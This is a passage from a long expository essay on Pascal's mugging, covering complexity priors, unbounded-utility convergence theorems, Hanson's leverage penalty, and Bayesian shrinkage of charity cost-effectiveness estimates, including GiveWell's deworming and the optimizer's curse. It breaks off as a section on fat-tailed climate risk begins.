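3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with more than 7 trillion layers, and Yudkowsky's original threat used 3↑↑↑↑3. Each arrow adds only a few bits to the number's description. The table assumes, for illustration, that each larger promise lengthens the story by 10 bits.

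| Lives promised | Length of the story | Prior | Expected number of lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A googol | 1,000 bits | 10<sup>−301</sup> | 10<sup>−201</sup> |
| A googolplex | 1,010 bits | 10<sup>−304</sup> | a number with about a googol digits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1,020 bits | 10<sup>−307</sup> | practically 3↑↑↑3 |

Pascal sensibly answers Bostrom's mugger by believing larger promises less. This answer fails under a complexity prior, because his belief cannot fall nearly as fast as the promises grow.

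An obvious fix is to penalize hypotheses for the time or memory their programs need, as well as for the programs' length. Yudkowsky doubted that such a penalty was correct, because it would favour a painted backdrop with tiny lights over a universe full of real galaxies, which takes far more computing.

### Expected values that do not converge

The problem arises even without a mugger. A person can wonder whether skipping breakfast will somehow save 3↑↑↑3 people. A complexity prior gives this hypothesis and infinitely many others a nonzero probability, and an expected value calculation has to include them all.

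An expected value summed over infinitely many hypotheses can be finite, infinite or undefined. Suppose the *n*th hypothesis has a probability of 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. If *n* lives would be saved under it, the terms shrink quickly and the total approaches 2. If 2<sup>*n*</sup> lives would be saved, every term adds exactly one life and the total grows without limit. If 3<sup>*n*</sup> lives would be saved when *n* is odd and lost when *n* is even, the running total swings ever more widely between positive and negative, so the expected value is undefined. Ordinary predictions avoid this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1.

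Two papers by the mathematician Peter de Blanc show how general the problem is. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves the simpler result, that if an agent gives every computable hypothesis at least a certain computable amount of probability, the expected values of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

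The later theorem, which de Blanc published in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), covers an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. An "environment" here is a rule that fixes what the agent will perceive after any series of actions. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Every computable environment has a probability above zero.
2. A computable formula gives a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
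3. Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
4. Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee as much of it as one likes.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

To prove this, de Blanc uses a function *B*(*n*), the largest number that any of the first *n* computer programs prints before stopping. No computable function *f* can stay above *B*. If one did, a program could find its own position *n* in the list, calculate *f*(*n*) and print a larger number. But *B*(*n*) is at least as large as anything program *n* prints, so *B*(*n*) would be larger than *f*(*n*).

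For each *n*, de Blanc then constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and will later deliver a utility of at least *B*(*n*). The second assumption keeps this environment's probability above 1/*q*(*n*), where *q* is some computable function. Since *B*(*n*) exceeds *q*(*n*) infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the sum are at least 1, and the sum does not converge. More evidence doesn't help, because these environments agree with all past observations and so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability.

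Rejecting any of the theorem's assumptions could avoid its conclusion. De Blanc admits that the assumption about perceptions is like assuming that people care about seeing their families and not about the families themselves. An agent could also consider fewer environments or have a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution is bounded utility. LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* warns against reading the theorem as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent, since one could equally blame the Solomonoff prior.

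*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, an idealized agent that combines Solomonoff induction with expected-utility maximization, and allows it a much wider range of goals. The paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events matter less the later they occur. Without this condition there may be no best policy, as when an agent must eventually press a button but always does better by waiting one more step. If the agent has finitely many options and possible perceptions at each step, continuity also makes utility bounded.

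*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utility and gives divergent sums infinite values of different sizes. A 90% chance of an infinitely valuable gamble is then worth more than a 10% chance of the same gamble. This helps compare such gambles, but it gives no reason to refuse the mugger.

### Do opposite possibilities cancel out?

Many readers of Yudkowsky's post answered that the stranger might do the opposite of what he says, for example by killing all those people *because* someone paid him. One reader compared the threat to the possibility that typing "QWERTYUIOP" causes immense suffering in a world outside our own. As with the dropped pencil, typing it seems just as likely to prevent such suffering.

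The lives that paying might save and the lives it might cost would cancel out in expectation only if the two probabilities agreed to roughly a googol decimal places. Suppose that paying has a 10<sup>−301</sup> chance of saving a googolplex lives, and that its chance of costing a googolplex lives is lower by one part in a million. The difference is 10<sup>−307</sup>, and multiplying it by a googolplex still gives a number with about a googol digits. Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that even if the probabilities balanced beforehand, the stranger's words would upset the balance unless they were exactly as likely under both hypotheses.

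Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so the mugger's request for one is evidence that he has no powers. This is a good reason to trust him less, but it doesn't solve the problem. If it changed the result of the calculation, people would be refusing because of an equally tiny chance of an equally vast harm, and their decisions would still depend on improbable fantasies.

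Hiller and Hasan's main defence is more careful. They continue Bostrom's dialogue and let Pascal choose a probability that falls as the promise grows:

$$P(\text{the mugger delivers } x \text{ days of bliss})=\frac{1}{10^6\times(x+1{,}000)}$$

With this formula, no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2<sup>*x*</sup> other muggers are silently making the same promise, and the expected value diverges again. Pascal can switch to a formula that falls faster, but his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

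A stranger gives Pascal a reason not to pay, using a version of the many-gods objection. For every fantastic reward Pascal might get by paying, he is equally likely to get one just as large by refusing. One of the other muggers, for example, might reward him specifically for keeping his wallet. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention only to the rewards for paying. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* observes that people can almost always name more claims with high stakes and low probabilities.

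Hiller and Hasan claim that small risks cancel only where Pascal has no reason to favour either side. For example, stepping away from a mugger reduces the chance of being knocked out, and driving is more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, so those risks do not cancel.

Most people see no reason to favour either side when they think about the mugger, but that is different from having a reason to think the two sides are exactly equal. An agent with a complexity prior would calculate both and find a difference. Also, when a sum does not converge, the answer can depend on how one pairs the terms. In the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, pairing each 1 with the −1 after it gives 0, while leaving the first 1 alone and pairing each −1 with the 1 after it gives 1. Pairing off the muggers therefore cannot show that their total is zero unless there is a reason to prefer that pairing.

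### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different solution in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. Even if worlds with enormous numbers of people are fairly probable, a random person in such a world is unlikely to be able to decide what happens to all the others. A leverage penalty therefore reduces the prior in proportion to the number of people one could affect.

Counting shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose that each person's fate depends on the decisions of at most 10 people. In a population of *M*, there are then at most 10*M* such dependencies. Anyone who decides the fate of *N* people accounts for *N* of them, so at most 10*M*/*N* people can be in that position. For a randomly chosen person,

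$$P(\text{deciding the fate of } N \text{ people})\leq\frac{10M/N}{M}=\frac{10}{N}$$

Under a complexity prior alone, a promise of a googolplex lives is hardly less probable than a promise of a googol. A leverage penalty lowers the probability in proportion to the number of lives promised, so that number cancels out of the expected value and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

Hanson's penalty depends on how rare a position of control must be, not on how good or bad the outcome would be, so it avoids the mistake of lowering a probability because the stakes are high. Yudkowsky had warned against that mistake in the discussion of his post, citing the physicists who had to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

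But the mugger can exploit that distinction with threats that don't require a large number of people. One commenter imagined him threatening to build a farm with an even larger number of suffering pigs. Another imagined a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. Yudkowsky later suggested that instead of counting people, we count all the points in the network of causes and effects. This covers pigs and giant minds as long as each point can carry only a limited amount of value.

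Another objection is that Solomonoff induction doesn't contain a leverage penalty. The mugger could say that all of his potential victims know they are powerless. Anyone deciding whether to pay would then know they weren't one of the victims, and a short program can specify "the one person with the choice". So the penalty has to be added as a separate principle. The best argument for it is that, among 3↑↑↑3 people, a great many would be hallucinating a conversation just like this one, so almost everyone who seemed to have such a choice would be mistaken.

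### Pascal's Muggle

A leverage penalty may make some hypotheses too hard to confirm. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a stranger who offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When his victim refuses, he tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The victim still refuses, because the penalty set the prior at one in a googolplex, and a hole in the sky is far too little evidence to overcome it.

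No evidence a person could receive would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Reaching even odds would take more than a googol bits of evidence, and human senses deliver perhaps a million bits a second. Yudkowsky puts the largest likelihood ratio a person could receive in a century at a 1 followed by 10<sup>26</sup> zeros, "at the absurdly most", but a googolplex has a googol zeros. As with Mrs Stewart's card guessing, the possibility of error also limits how far evidence can raise the probability. The chance that all of one's brain cells misfire and fake the evidence is tiny, but it is much greater than one in a googolplex. In practice, such a prior is hardly different from the zero that Cromwell's rule forbids.

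The problem also affects ordinary science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. A colleague rejects the equations because they would put people on Earth in a position to affect a googolplex lives. It would be very strange if physicists could dismiss a well-tested theory because of how many people it might allow to exist.

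The penalty does not cause this problem when the numbers are merely large. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived could affect some 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of future life. He puts the prior for being in such a special position at about 10<sup>−68</sup>. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which a person's eyes could supply in less than a millisecond if what the person sees is unique to life on Earth.

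The Muggle also made a mistake in refusing to pay. Let *N* be the number of lives promised, and let the prior be 1/*N*. If the likelihood ratio of the evidence is *L*, then

$$\text{expected lives saved}=N\times\frac{L}{L+N-1}\approx L$$

as long as *L* is much smaller than *N*. The size of the promise cancels out. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, the probability that the stranger is honest rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. The expected number of lives saved is then a billion, and it would still be a billion if he had promised 3↑↑↑3 lives. An expected-value maximizer should therefore ignore the stranger's numbers, look at his evidence, and pay once the sky opens.

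Yudkowsky found paying less stupid than refusing but still suspicious. The victim hands over the money while still practically certain it will do no good.

The rule also has an awkward result when there is no evidence at all. With *L* = 1, the expected gain is one life for five dollars, which is a bargain. The victim can even haggle, and offer a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. Yudkowsky concluded that the prior needs both penalties, one for complexity and one for leverage. If *K* is the length of a hypothesis in bits, the total over all hypotheses is then

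$$\sum_h \frac{2^{-K(h)}}{N(h)}\times N(h)=\sum_h 2^{-K(h)}\leq 1$$

so the expected number of lives converges.

Combining the penalties makes the mugger's task harder, though no longer impossible in principle. If his story takes 1,000 bits to describe, he needs about 1,000 bits of evidence before the expected gain reaches one life, however many lives he promises. The hole in the sky provides only about 30 bits. Correctly predicting 1,000 coin tosses would provide enough if luck were the only other explanation, but trickery and hallucination would both be far more probable than his story.

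### Revising the prior after the sky opens

If Yudkowsky saw the hole in the sky, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. If a hypothesis is false, evidence that favours it by 10 billion to one should turn up at most once in 10 billion trials. So someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> and then sees evidence that strong should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether they miscalculated the prior, instead of just updating to 10<sup>−90</sup>.

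The collider problem also arises here. A prior of one in a googolplex is conditional on the argument for the leverage penalty being sound, and nobody can be anywhere near that sure of an argument. Strong evidence for the "impossible" hypothesis is also evidence that the argument is wrong.

The mugger replies that if a hole in the sky would persuade Yudkowsky to take the story seriously, his probability for it must already be high enough for such evidence to raise it that far. Multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑3 gives an enormous expected value, so the mugger concludes that Yudkowsky should pay now, without waiting for the evidence.

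Yudkowsky admits that refusing makes him logically incoherent, but he thinks this is acceptable for someone with limited computing power. He compares it to a person who gives a theorem a 50% chance, then sees an intermediate result that makes the theorem almost obvious and raises the figure to 91%. The theorem followed from the axioms all along, but the person had not worked it out. Seeing a hole in the sky could likewise reveal a mistake in someone's reasoning about priors, but merely imagining the hole would not.

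He adds that one cannot raise the probability of every wild story just because one might be wrong about it, since the probabilities would then sum to more than 1. That is true, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as one in 3↑↑↑3. A complexity prior gives the mugger's story a probability of about 10<sup>−301</sup>, and its probabilities still sum to no more than 1. People who accept even a small chance that the leverage argument is mistaken seem to have to accept a figure close to that, and expected value then favours paying the mugger. Yudkowsky's proposal describes sensible behaviour better than it explains it, and he called the problem "wide-open".

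### The charge of dogmatism

Critics call it dogmatic to choose a prior that rules out enormous influence. People seem to decide to keep their money and then pick whatever prior supports that decision, when their beliefs are supposed to come first. Hiller and Hasan's mugger makes the same complaint when Pascal changes his formula.

One defence of a penalty on enormous influence compares it to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Nobody can justify Occam's razor from past experience without assuming that the future will resemble the past in some simple way. We accept it because we couldn't learn without it. Perhaps we should accept the penalty for a similar reason, since we couldn't make decisions without it.

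The comparison is only partly convincing. A preference for simplicity helps astronomers predict an asteroid's path, whereas a leverage penalty would lead the physicist's colleague to reject the simplest theory that fits the data. Hanson's counting argument is a better defence because it gives a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on wanting to refuse the mugger. But it covers only finite numbers of people. Ruling out infinite influence requires a prior of exactly zero, and with that prior even a person who had spent a million years in heaven could never begin to suspect that it would last for ever.

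### Refusing without changing the prior

Other replies do not change the prior. Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that someone who pays because of a story gives every swindler a reason to tell one. The victim can avoid this by ignoring mere words and paying only after a miracle. A being who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, so rewarding him would not attract many imitators. On this view, the victim pays after the miracle because the stranger no longer has anything to gain by lying, even if the victim still thinks the miracle is probably a dream.

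This is good advice for dealing with real swindlers, but it does not refute the calculation. Losing five dollars to every liar on Earth is trivial compared with even a 10<sup>−301</sup> chance of saving a googolplex lives. Defenders can reply that everyone who reasons the same way would also follow a policy of paying, including people in the vast worlds the mugger describes, where swindlers could do equally vast harm. That might restore the balance, but only by relying on the same kind of speculation as the mugger's promise.

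Shrinkage, bounded utility and probability discounting would all block the mugger too. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes a rule based on how far-fetched an outcome is. He compares the mugger with a warlord who, in return for pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both gambles are very unlikely to pay off, and Kaczmarek stipulates that they have the same expected value, but he would accept the warlord's offer and reject the mugger's.

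The difference, according to Kaczmarek, is that snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event in the world as we understand it, while the mugger's magic would force us to abandon that understanding. He would let people ignore outcomes that are possible only in models of the world that together get a tiny share of their confidence. This fits most people's reactions to the two offers. But a stable black hole that swallows the Earth is also possible only if physicists are badly wrong about the world, and Kaczmarek's rule could have allowed CERN to ignore that risk without checking the evidence from white dwarfs.

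## Charity estimates: how far to trust a large but rough number

Charitable giving has a milder version of the mugger's offer. The largest claimed benefits often rest on the roughest calculations, even though nobody is trying to swindle the donor. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, recommended Deworm the World, a charity that supported the treatment of children for parasitic worms. He relied on a published estimate that deworming costs $3.40 for each disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) it prevents. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Even if the 26% of the charity's budget spent on other work was wasted, he calculated, the cost would be only $4.60 per DALY.

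Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought allowances like this were often much too small. In *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011), he argued that donors should combine a rough estimate with a prior, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. People already do this with online reviews, trusting 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars over three that average 5. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

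### Averaging the estimate with a prior

Karnofsky applied the same idea to the good that a donation does. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the estimate *V* has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation *s*. Bayes' rule then gives an average of *μ* and *V*, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

$$\text{adjusted value}=\frac{\mu/\sigma^2+V/s^2}{1/\sigma^2+1/s^2}$$

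A Bayesian adjustment moves a rough estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, representing a donation of average value, and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes 9.9. With an error of 1 it becomes 5, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1.

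The mugger claims that paying him has some enormous value *X*. Karnofsky assumed that this claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*, and so set the error equal to *X* as well. The formula then gives

$$\frac{X/X^2}{1+1/X^2}=\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

The offer is worth at most 0.5, when *X* is 1. For large claims its value is close to 1/*X*, so a promise of a million is worth about a millionth. Someone who instead gave the mugger a fixed 99.99% chance of being wrong would value the offer at 0.0001*X*, which the mugger could make as large as he liked by raising *X*.

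The result depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of "Probing the Improbable", doubted that it should grow so fast and suggested the square root of *X* as one alternative. The table shows how much the growth rate affects the result.

| Error of the estimate | Adjusted value | Claim of 10 | Claim of 1,000 | Claim of 1,000,000 |
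|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | *X*/101 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9,901 |
| √*X* | *X*/(*X* + 1) | 0.91 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| *X* | *X*/(*X*² + 1) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

If the error stays fixed as the claim grows, the mugger wins again despite the prior. Karnofsky defended his assumption that the error grows with the claim by arguing that a back-of-the-envelope estimate should have the same chance of being worthless however high it is. That chance is about 16% when the error equals the claim. His assumption is sensible for a mugger, who can add as many zeros to his promise as he likes, but less so for an estimate built on measurements.

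Large estimates can count for more when the evidence behind them is better. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), also by Karnofsky, considers several independent estimates, each equal to *X* with an error of *X*. Averaging *K* of them cuts the error to *X*/√*K*, which raises the highest possible adjusted value from 0.5 to √*K*/2. Four estimates would double it, and a hundred would multiply it by ten. Karnofsky therefore recommended examining a charity from many unrelated angles. Repeating the calculation with the same data would help very little, because any errors in the data would affect every result.

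### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several estimates creates a bias even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two charities would each save 10 lives with a given grant, and an evaluator's independent estimates for them are each equally likely to be 5 or 15. There is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 15, so the higher estimate averages 12.5. A donor who always picks the charity with the higher estimate will save, on average, 2.5 fewer lives than estimated. With five such charities, the highest estimate averages 14.7.

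Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. If the three true values are 1 apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler first reported this figure as 0.22, which their 2007 correction attributed to a simulation error.

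In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse makes people too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make them choose badly. If all the estimates are equally rough and share the same prior, shrinking them toward that prior leaves their order unchanged. Choices get worse when some estimates are rougher than others, because the roughest are the most likely to be much too high.

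The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects averaged 0 lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Half were "grounded", with an error of 50 lives in each estimate, and half were "speculative", with an error of 200. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity in 93% of runs. Funding the grounded charity with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the charity with the highest estimate overall.

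Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same shrinkage that Karnofsky used. With a prior mean of 0, it multiplies each estimate by

$$\frac{1}{1+(s/\sigma)^2}$$

The multiplier is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a grounded estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 and a speculative estimate of 800 becomes 160. Each adjusted figure is the average true value of all the charities with the same estimate and the same error, so choosing the highest adjusted figure adds no further bias.

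The remedy requires knowing how widely the true effects vary and how large the errors are. Organisations with a lot of data can estimate both. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that one form of shrinkage reduced the bias better than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. Such estimates are harder for charity evaluators, who rarely see the true effects of what they fund.

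### A spreadsheet with five errors

The deworming estimate that Crouch cited came from a major international report on global health, whose chapter on intestinal worms had 18 authors. GiveWell spent months tracking down the spreadsheet behind it. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) describes five errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times as much.

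Nearly all of the claimed benefit came from curing one symptom, a lasting cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet gave the share of children in Latin America with this impairment as 22%, when the correct figure was 0.23%. It counted every child at risk as already affected, which inflated the number twentyfold, and it applied a figure meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000. An official table had also swapped the severity scores of this impairment and another symptom, so the spreadsheet rated it as only slightly less disabling than blindness, when it should have had the same score as anaemia.

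A simple check would have revealed the problem. The spreadsheet's inputs implied that roundworm caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children, while the official total for people of all ages worldwide was 915,000.

The corrected calculation probably overstated the cost per DALY, since it left out long-term effects. GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, or roughly 9 to 23 times the published cost, and it still considered deworming promising. Crouch's allowance for waste had raised the cost by only about a third. This supports Karnofsky's view that ad hoc discounts can be far too small. But one case doesn't show how common such errors are, especially since GiveWell chose to check the published estimate partly because it already looked suspicious.

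### How GiveWell adjusts its estimates now

GiveWell now discounts the individual inputs to a calculation according to how much it doubts them. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives deworming as an example. A long-running trial found that treating children for worms raised their income as adults by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, or an income gain of about 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the small effects on schooling. It barely discounts the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine, because several well-conducted trials broadly agree.

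GiveWell makes these adjustments by judgement, without a formal prior. It prefers them to shrinking the final figure because its staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than of how cost-effective a whole programme should be. GiveWell still refers readers to this approach in its research-strategy notes.

Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell prize for criticizing its methods, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of a simulated range. GiveWell replied that this would penalize uncertain programmes twice. That is true if the inputs already allow enough for uncertainty, but GiveWell found some that didn't. To account for insecticide resistance, its model cut the estimated effectiveness of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The difference came from very noisy tests on mosquitoes,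 and GiveWell planned to correct it.

titotal is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence, because it seems to judge each programme in isolation and ignore the effect of choosing the best-looking ones. If each adjusted figure really were the expected value given all the evidence, choosing the highest would add no bias. The open question is whether figures such as 13% are right, and GiveWell admits that it can't check them against the true effect on income.

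Adjusting the inputs also doesn't fix errors in the model's structure. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities, found that GiveWell's deworming model assumed 40 years of economic benefits with no decline, which conflicted with data from the main trial. This is a kind of argument failure, and discounting the initial income gain would correct it only by luck.

### Smallpox and the shape of the prior

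The most serious objection to Karnofsky's 2011 argument concerns its assumption of a normal prior. Carl Shulman, commenting on the GiveWell blog, observed that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. But under a normal prior centred on 0, the chance that a charity is even 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile is below 10<sup>−3,500</sup>. Fraud or error would always be a more probable explanation for evidence of such a charity, as it was for Mrs Stewart's card guessing. Someone who held this prior could not believe that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than most charity, even after smallpox was eradicated.

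Under the formula, a normal prior shrinks an estimate of 1,000 to 0.1, even if the estimate is accurate to about 10% (an error of 100).

Yudkowsky pointed out that in Karnofsky's example, where the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate as high as 10 has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning up. He argued that anyone who gets such an estimate should suspect that the prior or the assumed error is wrong, and not simply accept the formula's answer of 5. Other readers replied that Karnofsky had chosen extreme numbers to make the formula easy to follow.

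Shulman also showed that a normal prior absurdly implies that humanity will almost certainly not survive and spread to other stars. If it did, inexpensive work that prevents extinction, such as searching for large asteroids, would do an immense amount of good, and the prior rules out charities that good. Yudkowsky's physicist faced the same kind of reasoning about dark energy.

Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior on lives saved was unreasonable and suggested applying the formula to the logarithm of the number of lives. Ord thought the upper tail of the resulting log-normal prior was still too thin to account for smallpox eradication or the Green Revolution. He also noted that this prior assigns zero probability to charities that do harm.

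In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls so slowly that they can dominate the average. The Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed, although it looks much like a bell curve near its centre. Its chance of exceeding a large value is roughly inversely proportional to that value, so under this prior about one charity in 1,000 would be at least 100 times as good as a charity at the 90th percentile. The table compares the adjusted values under a normal and a Cauchy prior, both centred on 0 with a scale of 1.

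| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 980 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

The heavy-tailed prior hardly reduces an accurate estimate, so a success like smallpox vaccination can still be recognized. It still reduces a very rough estimate to less than 1, however large the claim. Karnofsky was therefore right that his case against rough estimates does not depend entirely on a bell curve. But the adjusted value no longer falls as the claim grows, so exaggerating does not weaken the mugger's case.

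An even heavier tail would let him gain. If the chance of a value above *X* fell only in proportion to 1/√*X*, the adjusted value of a claim of *X* with an error of *X* would grow roughly as √*X*. A distribution with such a tail has an infinite average, a problem that also arises with extreme climate change.

### Combining several models

Karnofsky (2014) proposed a more general method in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. People often have several ways of judging the same decision, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. Each of these models gives an expected value, with some uncertainty about what that value would be if someone corrected the model's flaws. In the simplest case, one averages these values using the same inverse-variance weighting as before, so a very uncertain model has little influence.

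Karnofsky worried that trying to be modest about probabilities could make someone very confident that a donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Someone who has no idea whether a donation will save 10<sup>50</sup> lives may feel that it would be overconfident to put the probability below one in a million. Multiplying that probability by 10<sup>50</sup> gives 10<sup>44</sup> expected lives saved. Karnofsky would treat this calculation as compatible with almost any answer and rely mostly on what donations usually achieve. He would still happily pay $1 for a *reliable* 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* was.

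A standard Bayesian would object that a probability should already average over everything one might learn, as the asteroid's impact probability did. A 50% chance of winning $100 would then have an expected value of $50, whether the 50% came from a fair coin or a guess about a new business. Karnofsky answers that the probability people reach by imagining a bet usually reflects only one of their models. This is a plausible account of how people think, but it leaves open how to find the overall probability, which Karnofsky thought might be harder than judging directly whether to act.

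Karnofsky also answered the objection about smallpox by saying that his prior describes an action's expected value, which the actual outcome can far exceed. An amateur investor may make enormous gains on several of a hundred purchases even if every purchase was a bad bet. This weakens the argument from famous successes, which people remember because they succeeded, but it does not explain why vaccination has repeatedly saved lives cheaply.

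A more serious difficulty is that Karnofsky worked with medians, because the very heavy-tailed distributions in his example gave unrealistically high means. He believed the same general conclusions hold for means, but expected value is a mean, and it can differ enormously from the median. Suppose the logarithm of a donation's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the median value is 1, the mean is about 23 billion.

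### Trusting the least trustworthy mugger

The same gap between median and mean affects estimates of tiny probabilities. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue by having Pascal's friend Arnauld urge him to plan for his own mistakes. In a simple model, half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of keeping their word and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, a mugger's average chance of being honest is

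$$\tfrac12\times10^{-16}+\tfrac12\times10^{-20}=5.0005\times10^{-17}$$

Each mugger hears Pascal's estimate and offers just enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days. The wallet is worth one.

| Pascal's estimate | Happy days offered | Expected days, using the average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−16</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.75 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 7,500 |

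Pascal should refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. This advice is odd but correct within the model, because the mugger who seems less honest has to promise 10,000 times as much, yet is just as likely to deliver. Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average probability. He would then still accept any large enough offer, however low his guess.

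Arnauld then supposes that Pascal's judgement is worth something. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the true probabilities follow a bell curve centred on −16 with a standard deviation of 2, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of 3. (The dialogue uses log odds, which are practically the same for such small probabilities.) Suppose Pascal estimates 10<sup>−12</sup>. Shrinkage moves the centre of the distribution to

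$$-16+\frac{2^2}{2^2+3^2}\times 4\approx-14.8$$

The median probability is therefore about 10<sup>−14.8</sup>, nearly 600 times smaller than Pascal's estimate. But the expected probability is higher than the median, and on a base-10 logarithmic scale the gap is half the variance times the natural logarithm of 10. The remaining variance is 36/13, or about 2.8, so the gap is about 3.2 orders of magnitude. This puts the expected probability near 10<sup>−11.6</sup>, more than twice Pascal's estimate.

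In the dialogue, Arnauld tells Pascal to divide the estimate by 225, but under the stated distributions Pascal should raise it slightly. He should lower only estimates above about 10<sup>−11.4</sup>, his average probability before he meets anyone. An estimate of 10<sup>−20</sup> should rise to about 10<sup>−14</sup>, nearly a million times higher, which further strengthens the advice to trust suspicious-looking muggers.

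Russell's practical concern is donors who must choose between malaria nets and a speculative project that might help far more people. Arnauld suggests that these donors should usually scale down their estimates for the speculative project. With these distributions, that would be a mistake for any estimate below 10<sup>−11.4</sup>. But scaling down would be right if donors tend to overestimate by several orders of magnitude. A record of past estimates could show whether they do, but no such record exists for projects that nobody has tried.

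## Extreme climate change: when the expected loss may be infinite

In 800,000 years of ice-core records before the industrial age, carbon dioxide never rose above 300 parts per million. By 2011 it had passed 390 and was rising far faster than at any time in that record (Weitzman 2011, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*). Martin Weitzman, an economist, argued that nobody can learn the chance of extreme warming from such limited experience, and that the expected loss could therefore be infinite. Unlike Pascal, who assumed an infinite reward in his wager, Weitzman derived the infinity by applying ordinary statistics to finite losses.

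### Why very high warming is hard to rule out

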